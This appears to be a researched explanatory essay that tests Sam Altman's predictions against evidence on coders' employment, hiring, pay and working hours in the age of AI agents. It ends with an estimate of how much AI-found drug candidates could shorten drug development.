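Spending gives a rougher estimate that doesn't depend on ε. If Salesforce's 8% growth were typical, coders' pay rose by 4% and their share of revenue stayed the same, companies could afford about 4% more coders. But that share may well fall if more of each dollar goes to computing.

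It would also be far from what Altman described to the bankers. If code uploads to GitHub keep growing by 80% a year, they will reach 100 times their present level in about eight years. Spending on software would take nearly 60 years to grow that much at 8% a year.

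## What has happened to coders' jobs, hiring and pay

American employers have more coders than they did when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they have been adding them much more slowly than before and have cut back on beginners. How good or bad this looks depends a lot on who counts as a coder.

### Programmers, developers and everyone else

Bessen counts 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than at ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, are less optimistic in *AI and Coder Employment*, partly because they count a wider group. They use a Labor Department database that rates how much programming matters in each occupation. The occupations above their cut-off, which include web developers, computer scientists and database administrators, employed about 5.7 million people in late 2022.

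| Who counts | How many | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers (Bessen) | 2.5 million in February 2026 | Up by over 400,000 since ChatGPT |
| Everyone in programming-heavy occupations (Crane and Soto) | About 5.7 million in November 2022 | Growth of about 1% a year since ChatGPT, after almost 5% a year before it |

If both counts are right, the number of coders who aren't called developers has fallen by about 200,000. Growth of 1% a year would have added roughly 190,000 people to the wider group by early 2026, but developers alone gained 400,000. Some of the others probably kept the same job and got a new title. This is only a rough estimate, because household surveys are also noisy for groups this small.

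The job title "computer programmer" has been in decline for decades, and in 2022 there were nearly five developers for every programmer. Counting only programmers can make the job market for coders look bleak even when the number of developers looks encouraging.

The Labor Department's database makes this worse because it has no programming score for software developers, and its list of their tasks includes so much design work and so many client meetings that they seem hardly to code at all. Crane and Soto checked how developers described their duties in the survey, decided that they obviously do code, and included them in the group. The slowdown still appears when developers are left out.

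ADP Research, an arm of the country's largest payroll company, found fewer American software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. That finding is difficult to reconcile with either count. ADP has data only on the firms that use its services, so the official surveys are probably a better guide to the total.

### The latest figures on hiring and pay

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, the latest month reported, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but only because thousands of people left the workforce. Coders make up less than 4% of American workers, so these totals are very weak evidence about coders' jobs.

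CompTIA, which sells training and certificates to tech workers, publishes a monthly analysis of technology jobs. Its *Technology workforce grows outside the tech sector* (2026), released on the same day as the November figures, reports that employers were adding tech workers and that hiring activity was well ahead of 2025. August was similar, with tech occupations growing across the economy while tech companies cut staff, according to CompTIA's *Technology occupations grow across US economy despite staffing pullback at tech companies* (2026).

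This is roughly the shift to other industries that Levie predicted, and Crane and Soto's figures partly fit it too. Since ChatGPT's release, the number of coders has been flat in the industries that rely on them most and has grown by about 2% a year in other industries. But growth in those other industries used to be nearly 4% a year, so they haven't made up for the stall.

Monthly figures vary widely. In July 2026, tech occupations lost about 26,000 jobs, yet unemployment among tech workers fell to 2.8%, compared with 4.3% nationally, according to CBINEWS's *美国就业市场整体下滑，但科技行业逆势增岗，软件开发岗最多* ("US job market shrinks, but tech adds jobs, most of all for software developers", 2026). Employers posted 46,082 openings for software developers that month, more than for any other tech job.

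The low unemployment rate for coders misses some people who want coding work but can't find it, because official statistics sort unemployed people by their last job. A computer science graduate who has never worked as a coder isn't counted as an unemployed coder, and one who gives up and takes a job in a café isn't counted as unemployed at all.

Job advertisements for software developers have partly recovered. Crane and Soto report that openings on the jobs site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, then stayed mostly flat. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that US software listings were up 15% by October 2026, led by senior and AI-related roles. If the two series are comparable, listings are still roughly 40% below their 2022 peak, though that peak was abnormal.

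Evidence from abroad is thinner but suggests a similar picture. In Britain, 48% of firms plan to increase their software hiring, according to The Global Recruiter's *Tech “Job-pocalypse” Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026). However, CodeYourFuture trains people for tech jobs, so it has a reason to publicize good news, and firms may not carry out their plans. In Australia, the computer society's magazine, Information Age, describes the situation in the title of its article *Why developer jobs are growing and nobody can get hired* (2026).

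Employment can grow even as hiring slows. Suppose a company has 100 coders and wants 101 next year. If 15 of them leave for other jobs, it has 16 openings. If people are nervous and only 5 leave, it has 6. The number of jobs grows by 1% either way, but an applicant has well under half the chance of being hired in the second case. In the United States, hiring and departures have both slowed since 2022 across all ages.

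Pay has barely moved. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) reports that American developers earn about $148,000 a year on average, slightly more than before, and that there were more of them per head of population in 2025 than in 2021. Crane and Soto looked for a break in coders' wages around 2022 and found none. Altman told the bankers that programmers would earn three times as much. Pay should be rising fast by now if demand for coders far exceeded supply, and falling if demand had collapsed. These figures show neither, although they may miss bonuses and company shares, which matter a lot at big tech firms.

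### Young coders in the payroll records

Government surveys reach too few people to track 23-year-old developers from month to month, but payroll records can. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. They kept only firms that stayed with ADP throughout the study period, so that new customers wouldn't look like new jobs. That left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month.

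They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do. GPT-4 rated each task. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service staff. They then compared people of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the paper in August with records up to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10% in the other three. The exposed groups therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). Workers over 35 show no such gap.

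Employment among young software developers fell about as much, dropping 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to Sivan's summary of the first version of the paper. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the main charts every month. In October 2026, they still showed large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest group, and growth for the rest.

The Stanford findings don't contradict Bessen's record, because a 20% fall in employment among the youngest developers barely affects the total. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample in 2022. If their share among developers was similar, losing a fifth of them reduced the total number of developer jobs by about 1.5%, which a small increase in hiring of older developers would offset.

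Newspapers have reported the decline as 13%, then 16%, then 19%, which makes it look faster than it was. The first two figures came from a statistical model that removed the effect of shocks hitting a whole firm at once, while the 19% is a plain comparison. On the plain comparison, the gap was already 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that the firm-adjusted estimates changed when they improved their data processing. The plain gap is more stable, but it rules out fewer other explanations.

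The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, not because they let more of them go, since departures fell at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere. Base pay hardly changed. The employment losses were concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude rather than work through them with it. In occupations with more collaborative use, employment of workers over 40 rose slightly.

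### Studies that found less

Critics, including economists at Google, objected as soon as the first version appeared (Fortune, 2026). Other researchers have since found smaller effects, or found the same effects but attributed them to a different cause.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), whom Crane and Soto cite, linked surveys of Danish workers' chatbot use to official employment records and found little change in wages or employment. This design is stronger in one way, because it measures workers' AI use instead of guessing it from their occupation. It is weaker for studying beginners, because a survey of workers leaves out people who weren't hired. The study also covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which couldn't finish a day's coding alone.

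Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring shrinks a lot after accounting for remote work, which may make beginners harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same method on the ADP data and still found the link, so the studies seem to disagree because they use different data. Frank and colleagues (2026) found that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT.

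Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis using the American Community Survey, a very large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP records, but by only 2 points in the survey, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the 13-point gap probably doesn't describe young Americans in general.

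It may still hold for coders, though. The gap in professional, information and financial services was 23 points in the ADP records and 21 in the survey. Nearly all of the difference between the two sources comes from schools, hospitals and government, and most coders work elsewhere.

### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

ChatGPT's effect on coders' jobs is hard to isolate because three other developments around the time of its release could each have reduced employment without AI. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, tech firms were recovering from a pandemic hiring spree, and a tax change had just made software development more expensive.

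Crane and Soto partly separated changes specific to coders from changes across whole industries by calculating how many coders there would be if each industry had kept its share of them constant. If a bank cuts its whole staff by 5% because interest rates rose, for example, it should lose about 5% of its coders, and their share of its workforce should stay the same. If the bank grows but its number of coders doesn't, something has affected coders in particular. Relative to the constant-share benchmark, the actual number of coders has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before. Occupations with little exposure to AI showed no consistent change.

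Over three years, that adds up to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs than there might otherwise have been. Crane and Soto warn against reading this as 500,000 jobs destroyed by AI, since many of the people who might have held those jobs found other work, perhaps as managers who now do some coding. The estimate is also fragile, because about half the results stopped being statistically significant when they made their group of occupations a quarter larger or smaller.

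Higher interest rates probably explain part of the early fall in hiring. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites two papers that date the start of the decline in exposed occupations to after the first rate rise but before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates do a poor job of explaining why young workers fell behind. In their August paper, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates left the gap almost unchanged, at 18 points. But their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affect software start-ups. Employers were still struggling with interest rates, among other things, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

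**Over-hiring** accounts well for the stall in the tech industry. Crane and Soto found that employment in coder-heavy industries is about where one would expect, given its growth before the pandemic and how other industries have fared since. Over-hiring accounts less well for coders losing ground within those industries. The number of coders had only just reached its pre-pandemic trend by late 2022, so there was no obvious surplus to cut. Among young workers, the exposed occupations gained 13 points on the others early in the pandemic and have since lost 30, so the end of the boom explains only 13 of the 30 points lost.

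**Taxes.** From 2022, American firms had to spread their deductions for research costs, which usually include coders' salaries, over several years. A start-up that earns $1 million and spends it all on coders has made no profit, but if it can deduct no more than a fifth of those salaries in the first year, it owes tax on at least $800,000. That gives it a real reason to hire fewer coders. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap among young workers is just as large when tech firms or computer occupations are excluded. This shows that taxes can't explain what happened to young accountants or receptionists, but they could still have reduced the hiring of coders. Better evidence against the tax explanation is that the gap kept widening after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025.

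Neither study can rule out offshoring as an explanation for coders. In Crane and Soto's method, a firm that moves its junior coding work from Ohio to India would look the same as one that gives the work to an AI agent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same gap in jobs that people can't do remotely, such as bank telling, but coding is one of the easiest jobs to do remotely. The only hint against offshoring is that Crane and Soto's result holds without the contract software industry, which employs about a third of coders and seems the most likely to send work abroad.

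When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the 18-point gap halved. In occupations where most people have degrees, young workers did badly whether or not AI could do much of their work. Young coders may therefore have done badly partly because young graduates did in general, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted their studies. Alternatively, AI may be good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes some of AI's real effect.

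The timing suggests that interest rates and the end of the hiring spree caused most of the decline in 2022 and 2023, and that AI has contributed a growing share since. The AI models of 2022 could barely write a working program, so they are unlikely to have caused that year's collapse in job advertisements. Coders began to fall clearly behind Crane and Soto's benchmark only in mid-2024. The Stanford lab reports similar timing for young workers. With its fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant in 2024, and the lab says other causes probably explain the earlier part.

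### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

In February 2026, Block, the company behind Cash App and the payment service Square, announced it would lay off 4,000 people. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI was "enabling a new way of working" with smaller teams. Narayanan and Kapoor call this and two other widely reported stories "AI washing", in which a company presents ordinary cuts as the result of new technology. A chief executive who has hired too many people has an incentive to explain layoffs this way.

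Payroll records support the view that AI isn't causing mass layoffs. Departures fell in exposed occupations, when mass layoffs should have made them rise. However, one study of unemployment claims in California, by Hyman and colleagues (2026), found suggestive signs of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. The 4,000 people Block laid off would have made up less than 0.1% of the coders in Crane and Soto's group, even if all of them had been coders.

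But a company can sincerely cite AI as the reason for layoffs and still be wrong about what AI can do. Crane and Soto point out that hiring and firing are expensive, so a firm that expects AI to do more of the work soon may stop hiring before AI has saved it any time. Dorsey may have laid people off because of what he expected agents to be able to do in 2027. If so, the layoffs were about AI, but they are poor evidence that AI could already do the work.

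Later hiring would help distinguish these cases. A company that cut too deeply has to fill the jobs again, so Block's headcount over the next year or two will be better evidence than its announcement. But if Block used contractors or hired in a cheaper country, its headcount would still look as though AI had replaced everyone it laid off.

Narayanan and Kapoor think there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs follow once AI reaches some level of ability. That conclusion seems too strong, because employers who want fewer coders can start by not opening new positions, as Amodei expected. Payroll records do show fewer openings for beginners, though an ordinary slow job market would look the same at this stage.

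### Beginners and veterans

So far, junior and senior coders have had quite different experiences of AI. Raymond and Dillon found that hiring fell mainly in junior, coding-heavy roles, which agrees with the payroll records. In the Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026), new computer science graduates describe struggling to find work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that young and experienced workers fare differently because they rely on different kinds of knowledge. Much of what a new graduate knows is in textbooks and manuals, which language models are trained on. A veteran also knows things nobody wrote down, such as why the payment system fails on the last day of the month. In the ADP data, young people did worse in occupations that rely on formal knowledge, and experienced people did better in those that rely on practice. This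 is suggestive at most, since the pattern for young people disappears after adjusting for education.

It does fit what agents do best, which is the small, easily checked tasks that companies used to give beginners. Beginners were rarely worth their salaries at first. Suppose one costs $100,000 a year and produces $70,000 worth of simple fixes and tests while learning. The firm loses $30,000 and hopes to earn it back later. If an agent can do most of the fixes for a few thousand dollars, the beginner's contribution may drop to $20,000. The firm then loses $80,000 on somebody who may leave for a competitor in two years.

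AI could also make beginners more useful sooner. In *The Real Impact of AI on the Developer Job Market*, Chelsea Troy, a senior engineer at Mozilla who also teaches at the University of Chicago, discusses with Lorica (2026) how coding tools could let engineers experiment more and test alternatives. Someone who tries five designs in a week might learn in one year what used to take three. If many beginners learn this way, employers should eventually notice that they have become good value for their pay. The pay data contain a faint hint of this. For a while after ChatGPT's release, base pay grew faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones. But this may only mean that firms stopped hiring lower-paid beginners and kept the higher-paid ones.

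The modest declines among developers in their late twenties may be a delayed effect of fewer people getting first jobs a few years earlier. Someone who failed to get a first job at 23 in 2023 is 26 in 2026, and is now missing from the next age group. This gap would move into older age groups even if employers treated 28-year-olds as they always had.

A fall in the hiring of beginners would eventually reduce the number of experienced coders. A profession that takes in 100,000 beginners a year, each of whom works for 40 years, has 4 million coders. If it took in 20% fewer beginners for five years and then recovered, it would end up 100,000 coders short, or 2.5%, which employers would hardly notice. If it took in half as many for ten years, it would be 500,000 short, and over the next decade employers would find about half the usual number of coders with ten years' experience.

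No single company has much reason to prevent this shortage, because the company that trains a beginner pays the whole cost and any competitor can then hire the trained coder. Governments or professional bodies could share the cost, as they do with junior doctors, but they would have to start years before the shortage appeared.

There will be a shortage if agents still need experienced people to direct and check them in 2040. Companies will then badly need the coders they didn't train in 2026, and those who did get in will be very well paid. If agents can do that work themselves by then, there will be no shortage, and a 23-year-old who couldn't find a first coding job will have missed a shorter career than they expected.

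## Whether coders who use AI work more

Coders who keep their jobs could get busier even as the number of coding jobs falls. Suppose a company has 50 coders who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 100,000 hours in total. If AI agents cut the work that needs people by 20%, to 80,000 hours, and the company cuts its coders by 30%, to 35, each remaining coder works about 2,286 hours a year. That is 14% more than before, or nearly six extra hours on a 40-hour week.

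Each coder could also work less while employment grows. If the total hours of work grew by 10% and the company hired 15% more coders, each would work about 4% less. Employment figures therefore can't show how much each coder works.

### Altman's reasons for expecting busier lives

On the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, Altman told host Ti Morse that technology had long promised people leisure, but the four-hour workweek had never arrived on a large scale. He didn't expect AI to change that, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman says AI won't shorten the workweek* (2026). He argued that people want more as they become able to do more and judge themselves against each other in "a relative game", so any time AI saves goes into new products and ambitions. ¡Hola! also quotes him as saying that "the desire to want to be useful to other people" will remain. Altman said people will complain about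 being so busy, "but secretly we're going to be happy".

Tangermann objects that in practice this means heavier workloads and burnout, and that people who keep their jobs after layoffs often take on their former colleagues' work, like the 35 coders in the example above. TechSpot adds that Altman seems to assume everyone has a satisfying, creative career. Someone with a monotonous job would be unlikely to turn down shorter hours for the same pay.

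Altman's own explanation is also a reason to doubt that the outcome will be good for coders. If they work late to keep up with rivals who are doing the same, they all get more tired without any of them getting ahead.

In an April policy paper, OpenAI had instead proposed a 32-hour, four-day week as an "efficiency dividend" from AI, according to Actionable Futurist's *AI, Superintelligence and the Four-Day Week* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since Altman may favor a shorter week and still expect most employers not to offer one. Yet some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the BBC that major development pushes can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours a week, as TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports. The race to release new models could explain those hours even if the AI tools had no effect.

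### Eight months inside a technology company

The best-known study of AI and workloads appeared in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with 200 employees for eight months. Staff could use AI tools freely but didn't have to, according to Fortune (2026). Ye was regularly on site, attending meetings and watching how people organized their days. She also conducted more than 40 interviews across engineering, design, operations and other departments.

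Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for Berkeley's business school, that AI had intensified people's work, often without anyone asking them to do more. They took on tasks that used to belong to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, and they worked on several tasks at once, running AI in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting.

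This is good evidence of how work can expand, because Ye watched it happen, but weak evidence of how common or large the effect is. The study covers one company, has no comparison group, relies on observation and interviews rather than timesheets, and was still in progress when the article came out.

The difference between how people felt in the moment and how they felt overall surprised Ye most. While prompting and experimenting, they talked about momentum. Looking back, some described feeling busier, more stretched and less able to disconnect. Altman expects people to complain in public and be happy in secret, but these employees enjoyed the work while doing it and had doubts when they reflected on it.

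### How many hours coders work

ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring employees, compared the activity of over 9,100 office workers at more than 450 companies between April and September 2026. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the average workday was 7.6 hours for people who didn't use AI and between 8.4 and 9.1 hours for heavy users. AI may not have caused this difference of 48 to 90 minutes, because people with too much to do have more reason to use AI. Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) describes the measure as the *span* of the workday. If that means the time from first to last activity, someone who stops at five and answers one message at eight would be counted as working three extra hours.

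The most detailed evidence about coders comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests (code changes submitted for approval) they completed each month within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI. The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month.

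Most of the increase in output did not come from working more days. The developers' active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. Activity outside normal hours grew from 7% to 11% of the total. If total activity doubled, the amount outside normal hours roughly tripled, though from a low level. Some of this activity may not be people working late, because an agent that someone started at 5 p.m. can submit its code at 9 p.m., after that person has stopped working.

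Multitudes, a New Zealand company that helps businesses track software work, found a similar pattern among more than 500 developers in late 2025. The developers completed 27.2% more pull requests and saved 19.6% more code outside their normal working hours, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. Out-of-hours work grew more slowly than output, so it may have become a slightly smaller share of their work. The report doesn't prove that AI caused either change.

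So coders who use AI probably do work somewhat longer, but their hours have grown by much less than their output.

Surveys make the increase in hours look more widespread. LeadDev's *AI coding is addictive. Engineers are paying the price* (2026) reports that 45% of respondents to LeadDev's 2026 survey for engineering leaders said they were working more hours than a year earlier, up from 38% in 2025. Among the most senior engineers, the share rose from 28% to 53%. Nearly half of engineers felt emotionally drained every week. However, the survey doesn't show how many extra hours people worked, and the 38% in 2025 suggests that longer hours were already common before agents could do much of the job. Layoffs could also have caused part of the rise.

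### Several agents at once

Orestis Ioannou, a vice president of technology who still writes software, used to have two or three serious tasks a week and could finish one before starting the next. In *AI Promised Less Work. I Have Never Worked More* (2026), he describes running several agents in parallel, with one making a change, another investigating a fault and a third working through a review. Each agent needs his attention only occasionally, but every interruption means recalling a different problem and the decisions he has already made about it.

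If a coder runs five agents and each needs an answer twice an hour, they interrupt her every six minutes on average. Even if each answer takes only a minute, she may find it impossible to concentrate on anything else.

Most people don't run many agents at once yet, even at OpenAI. On 11 June 2026, the median employee there had Codex running for 2.5 hours, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026). Employees at the 99th percentile recently averaged about 71 hours a day, adding together the time of all their agents, which is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock or seven running for a ten-hour working day. Their total had grown by 88% in about two months, so heavy parallel use may soon be less unusual.

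### More code to review

Someone has to check what the agents produce. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew about twice as fast as the number of reviewers.

| At the company with the doubling target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests per reviewer (before = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
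| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests, and they were much longer, so checking everything would have meant reading about 3.5 times as many lines. Reviewers evidently didn't do this, since the median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

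Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents and found that 69% thought agents write code faster than people can review it line by line. The respondents were volunteers and all were current users, so the survey left out anyone who had tried agents and given up.

Less careful review saves time now but may create work later. The study by He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers had to reverse. That is reassuring, although this measure wouldn't reveal code that works but is hard to maintain. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said their code had become more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

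People who didn't use the agent do some of the checking. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that at JetBrains, which makes tools for coders, 55% of the employees who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had written. Handling it took a mean of 1.6 hours a week, and team leads did so more often than others. In a survey by the software company Atlassian, described in InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), engineering leaders also spent more time than developers managing and correcting AI's output.

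### Evenings and higher targets

An AI agent that stops to ask a question at six in the evening will wait until morning unless somebody answers it. A one-minute reply could gain fifteen hours of progress, so it is tempting to check one more time before bed. Steve Yegge, a developer and blogger who believes AI makes coders ten times as productive, has called this kind of work "genuinely addictive". According to LeadDev, he described suddenly falling asleep after long sessions and regretted helping to set unrealistic standards for the industry.

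Employers have raised their standards too. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools, according to He and colleagues, and Salesforce set minimum monthly targets for spending on AI, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Meta's chief technology officer said employees should use the time AI saves to do more work, and called a request for extra days off "very dumb", TechSpot reports.

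The effect of such pressure is hard to separate from the appeal of the tools. At the company with the doubling target, output barely changed when the company announced the target to everyone, and rose when each developer began using AI. But Multitudes' chief executive, Lauren Peate, told Scientific American that people she interviewed felt pressure to get more done, and that this seemed to contribute to their longer hours. Ye thinks the two reinforce each other: people do more because AI makes it easy and exciting, their managers get used to it, and the extra effort becomes the new minimum.

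### Coders who find the work easier

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of coders said AI agents reduced their workload, and 72% said agents made coding more enjoyable. Yet 63% found at least five of ten kinds of supervision, such as understanding code they hadn't written, very or extremely demanding. Half of the respondents said both that agents reduced their workload and that supervising them was this demanding.

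The JetBrains survey found a similar mixture. Among technical staff who used agents, 51% reported a lower mental load and 31% a higher one. The median time saved was 10 hours a week, but people seem to have spent much of it on extra work. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 44 descriptions of work that people said they had done only because they had an agent, and only one was of work that would have happened anyway, more slowly. In others, people had fixed faults in programs they didn't know or tackled problems they would otherwise have put off. A coder who finishes a 20-hour task in 10 hours appears to save 10 hours, but if they would never have started it without AI, it has added 10 hours to their week.

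Reports of large time savings may also fade as people get used to the tools. In Atlassian's survey, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least 10 hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ. The tools improved over that year, so a decline in their quality is unlikely to explain the drop. Developers may have started comparing their work with the previous year's AI-assisted pace rather than with coding by hand, or checking the AI's output may have taken up more of the time it saved.

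Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, argues that the benefits of AI go mainly to senior coders and those in richer countries. Senior engineers were also the group most likely to report longer hours in LeadDev's survey, so gaining the most from AI doesn't necessarily mean working less.

Altman's "relative game" does appear in the survey by Wu and colleagues. Coders who found it harder to monitor agents while doing other tasks were more likely to say that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work, and that other people's productivity with agents made them doubt their own way of working. Both correlations were modest, at about 0.34 and 0.37. The doubt could come before the difficulty with monitoring, since a coder who worries about falling behind may take on more agents than she can comfortably watch.

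## What finding a treatment for a major disease would mean

Altman also said in the Berman interview that he hopes AI will have found a candidate treatment for a major disease within a couple of years, EconoTimes reported, with testing and review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still to come. Counting from October 2026, that would be by about October 2028.

Finding a drug candidate is a much smaller achievement than finding a cure. A candidate is a compound or other therapy chosen for development as a medicine but not yet shown to be safe and effective in people. If AI finds a good candidate for Alzheimer's disease in 2028 that fails in patients in 2033, Altman's hope will have come true without any patient being better off. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in November 2026 and predicted huge medical advances within about 18 months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI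 president says AI could make death a choice* (2026).

Altman based his hope on AI's progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply. The comparison with medicine is imperfect because the only way to find out whether a drug works in people is to give it to people and wait.

### From a biological target to the pharmacy

Drug development usually starts with a target, most often a protein that seems to drive the disease. Picking the right one is hard because a protein that is abundant in sick people may be a result of the disease, not its cause. Researchers then look for a compound that acts on the target. Chemists make many variations of it, hoping for one that is strong enough, reaches the right organ and doesn't damage the liver. The best one becomes the drug candidate.

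Researchers next test the drug in cells and animals, largely to find a safe starting dose. An American company then needs the FDA's permission to give the drug to people. Phase I trials test safety and dose in about 50 people, often healthy volunteers. Phase II trials look for the first evidence of benefit in a couple of hundred patients. Phase III trials are meant to confirm that benefit in larger groups. They average about 630 patients each, and there is usually more than one. The company sends the FDA the results and evidence that it can manufacture the drug to a consistent standard, and the FDA decides whether to approve the drug.

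*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the length, cost and success rate of each stage of drug development. It uses FDA records, published research and thousands of contracts for clinical trials, mostly from 2000 to 2018. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives more recent success rates, for 2014 to 2023.

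| Stage | Months until the next stage (or approval) | Cost per candidate, millions of 2018 dollars | Success rate, Sertkaya and colleagues | Success rate, Norstella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31.2 | 11.8 | 68% | – |
| Phase I | 16.6 | 7.1 | 60.2% | 47% |
| Phase II | 27.2 | 21.0 | 35.9% | 28% |
| Phase III | 25.9 | 89.3 | 65.5% | 55% |
| FDA review | 16.2 | 2.6 | 88.3% | 92% |

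(The months and costs come from Sertkaya and colleagues.)

These stages add up to 117 months, or nearly ten years, of which about seven come after the first human trial begins. Other estimates of that last period are longer. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites an average of 10.5 years from Phase I to approval between 2011 and 2020. Much of the difference is probably because Sertkaya and colleagues allow for overlap between phases. IQVIA (2026), which runs trials and sells data about them, puts median clinical development time at 10 years in 2025.

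The chance that a candidate entering trials becomes a medicine is the product of the success rates. With Norstella's figures, that is

*0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067*

Of 1,000 candidates that enter Phase I, 470 reach Phase II, 132 reach Phase III and 72 reach regulators, who approve 67, or one in 15. With the higher success rates from Sertkaya and colleagues, one in eight is approved, or one in 12 counting from the laboratory and animal tests.

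Norstella points out that companies drop some of the others for commercial reasons, because a drug that would be neither the first nor the best of its kind wouldn't earn back the investment. The Phase I success rate has fallen from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%, partly because companies now use biological markers to spot weak drugs earlier, which is much better than dropping them after an $89 million Phase III programme.

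The odds of approval also depend on the disease. Sertkaya and colleagues put the odds for a drug at the laboratory stage at 17.8% for blood diseases, 15.5% for infections, 6.7% for diseases of the brain and nervous system, and 4.1% for cancer. An Alzheimer's candidate found by AI would therefore have about a one in 15 chance of approval if it were no better than the average nervous system candidate.

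Failures also account for most of the spending. Developing an approved drug costs $172.7 million on average, including studies after approval. Adding the cost of failures raises this to $515.8 million, and adding the return that investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879.3 million. Deloitte, which counts from discovery to launch, puts the average at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

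### If discovery takes weeks

On 6 December 2026, Altman described teams of up to 10,000 AI agents working on hard problems in parallel. He said one year of scientific work might then rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026). But he also said a drug candidate found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacture and approval.

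How much of the total wait would disappear depends on how long discovery takes now, which is less certain than the rest. Kimmitt and Vieira (2020), who reviewed the research on development times, found that most of it covers the clinical stage. Suppose it takes *D* years to choose a target and find a compound, and *R* years to do everything afterwards. If discovery shrinks to almost nothing, the share of time saved is

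*D / (D + R)*

If discovery (*D*) now takes four years and the remaining stages take about ten, as Sertkaya and colleagues' figures suggest, eliminating discovery time would cut the total from about 14 years to 10, a saving of 29%. With IQVIA's ten years for the clinical part and the same time for laboratory and animal tests as in the first estimate, the total would fall from about 17 years to 13, a saving of 24%. If discovery now takes only two years, the savings are 17% and 14%.

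At the faster of these two speeds, a candidate found in October 2028 would reach pharmacies in the summer of 2038, but only one in 12 candidates gets that far.

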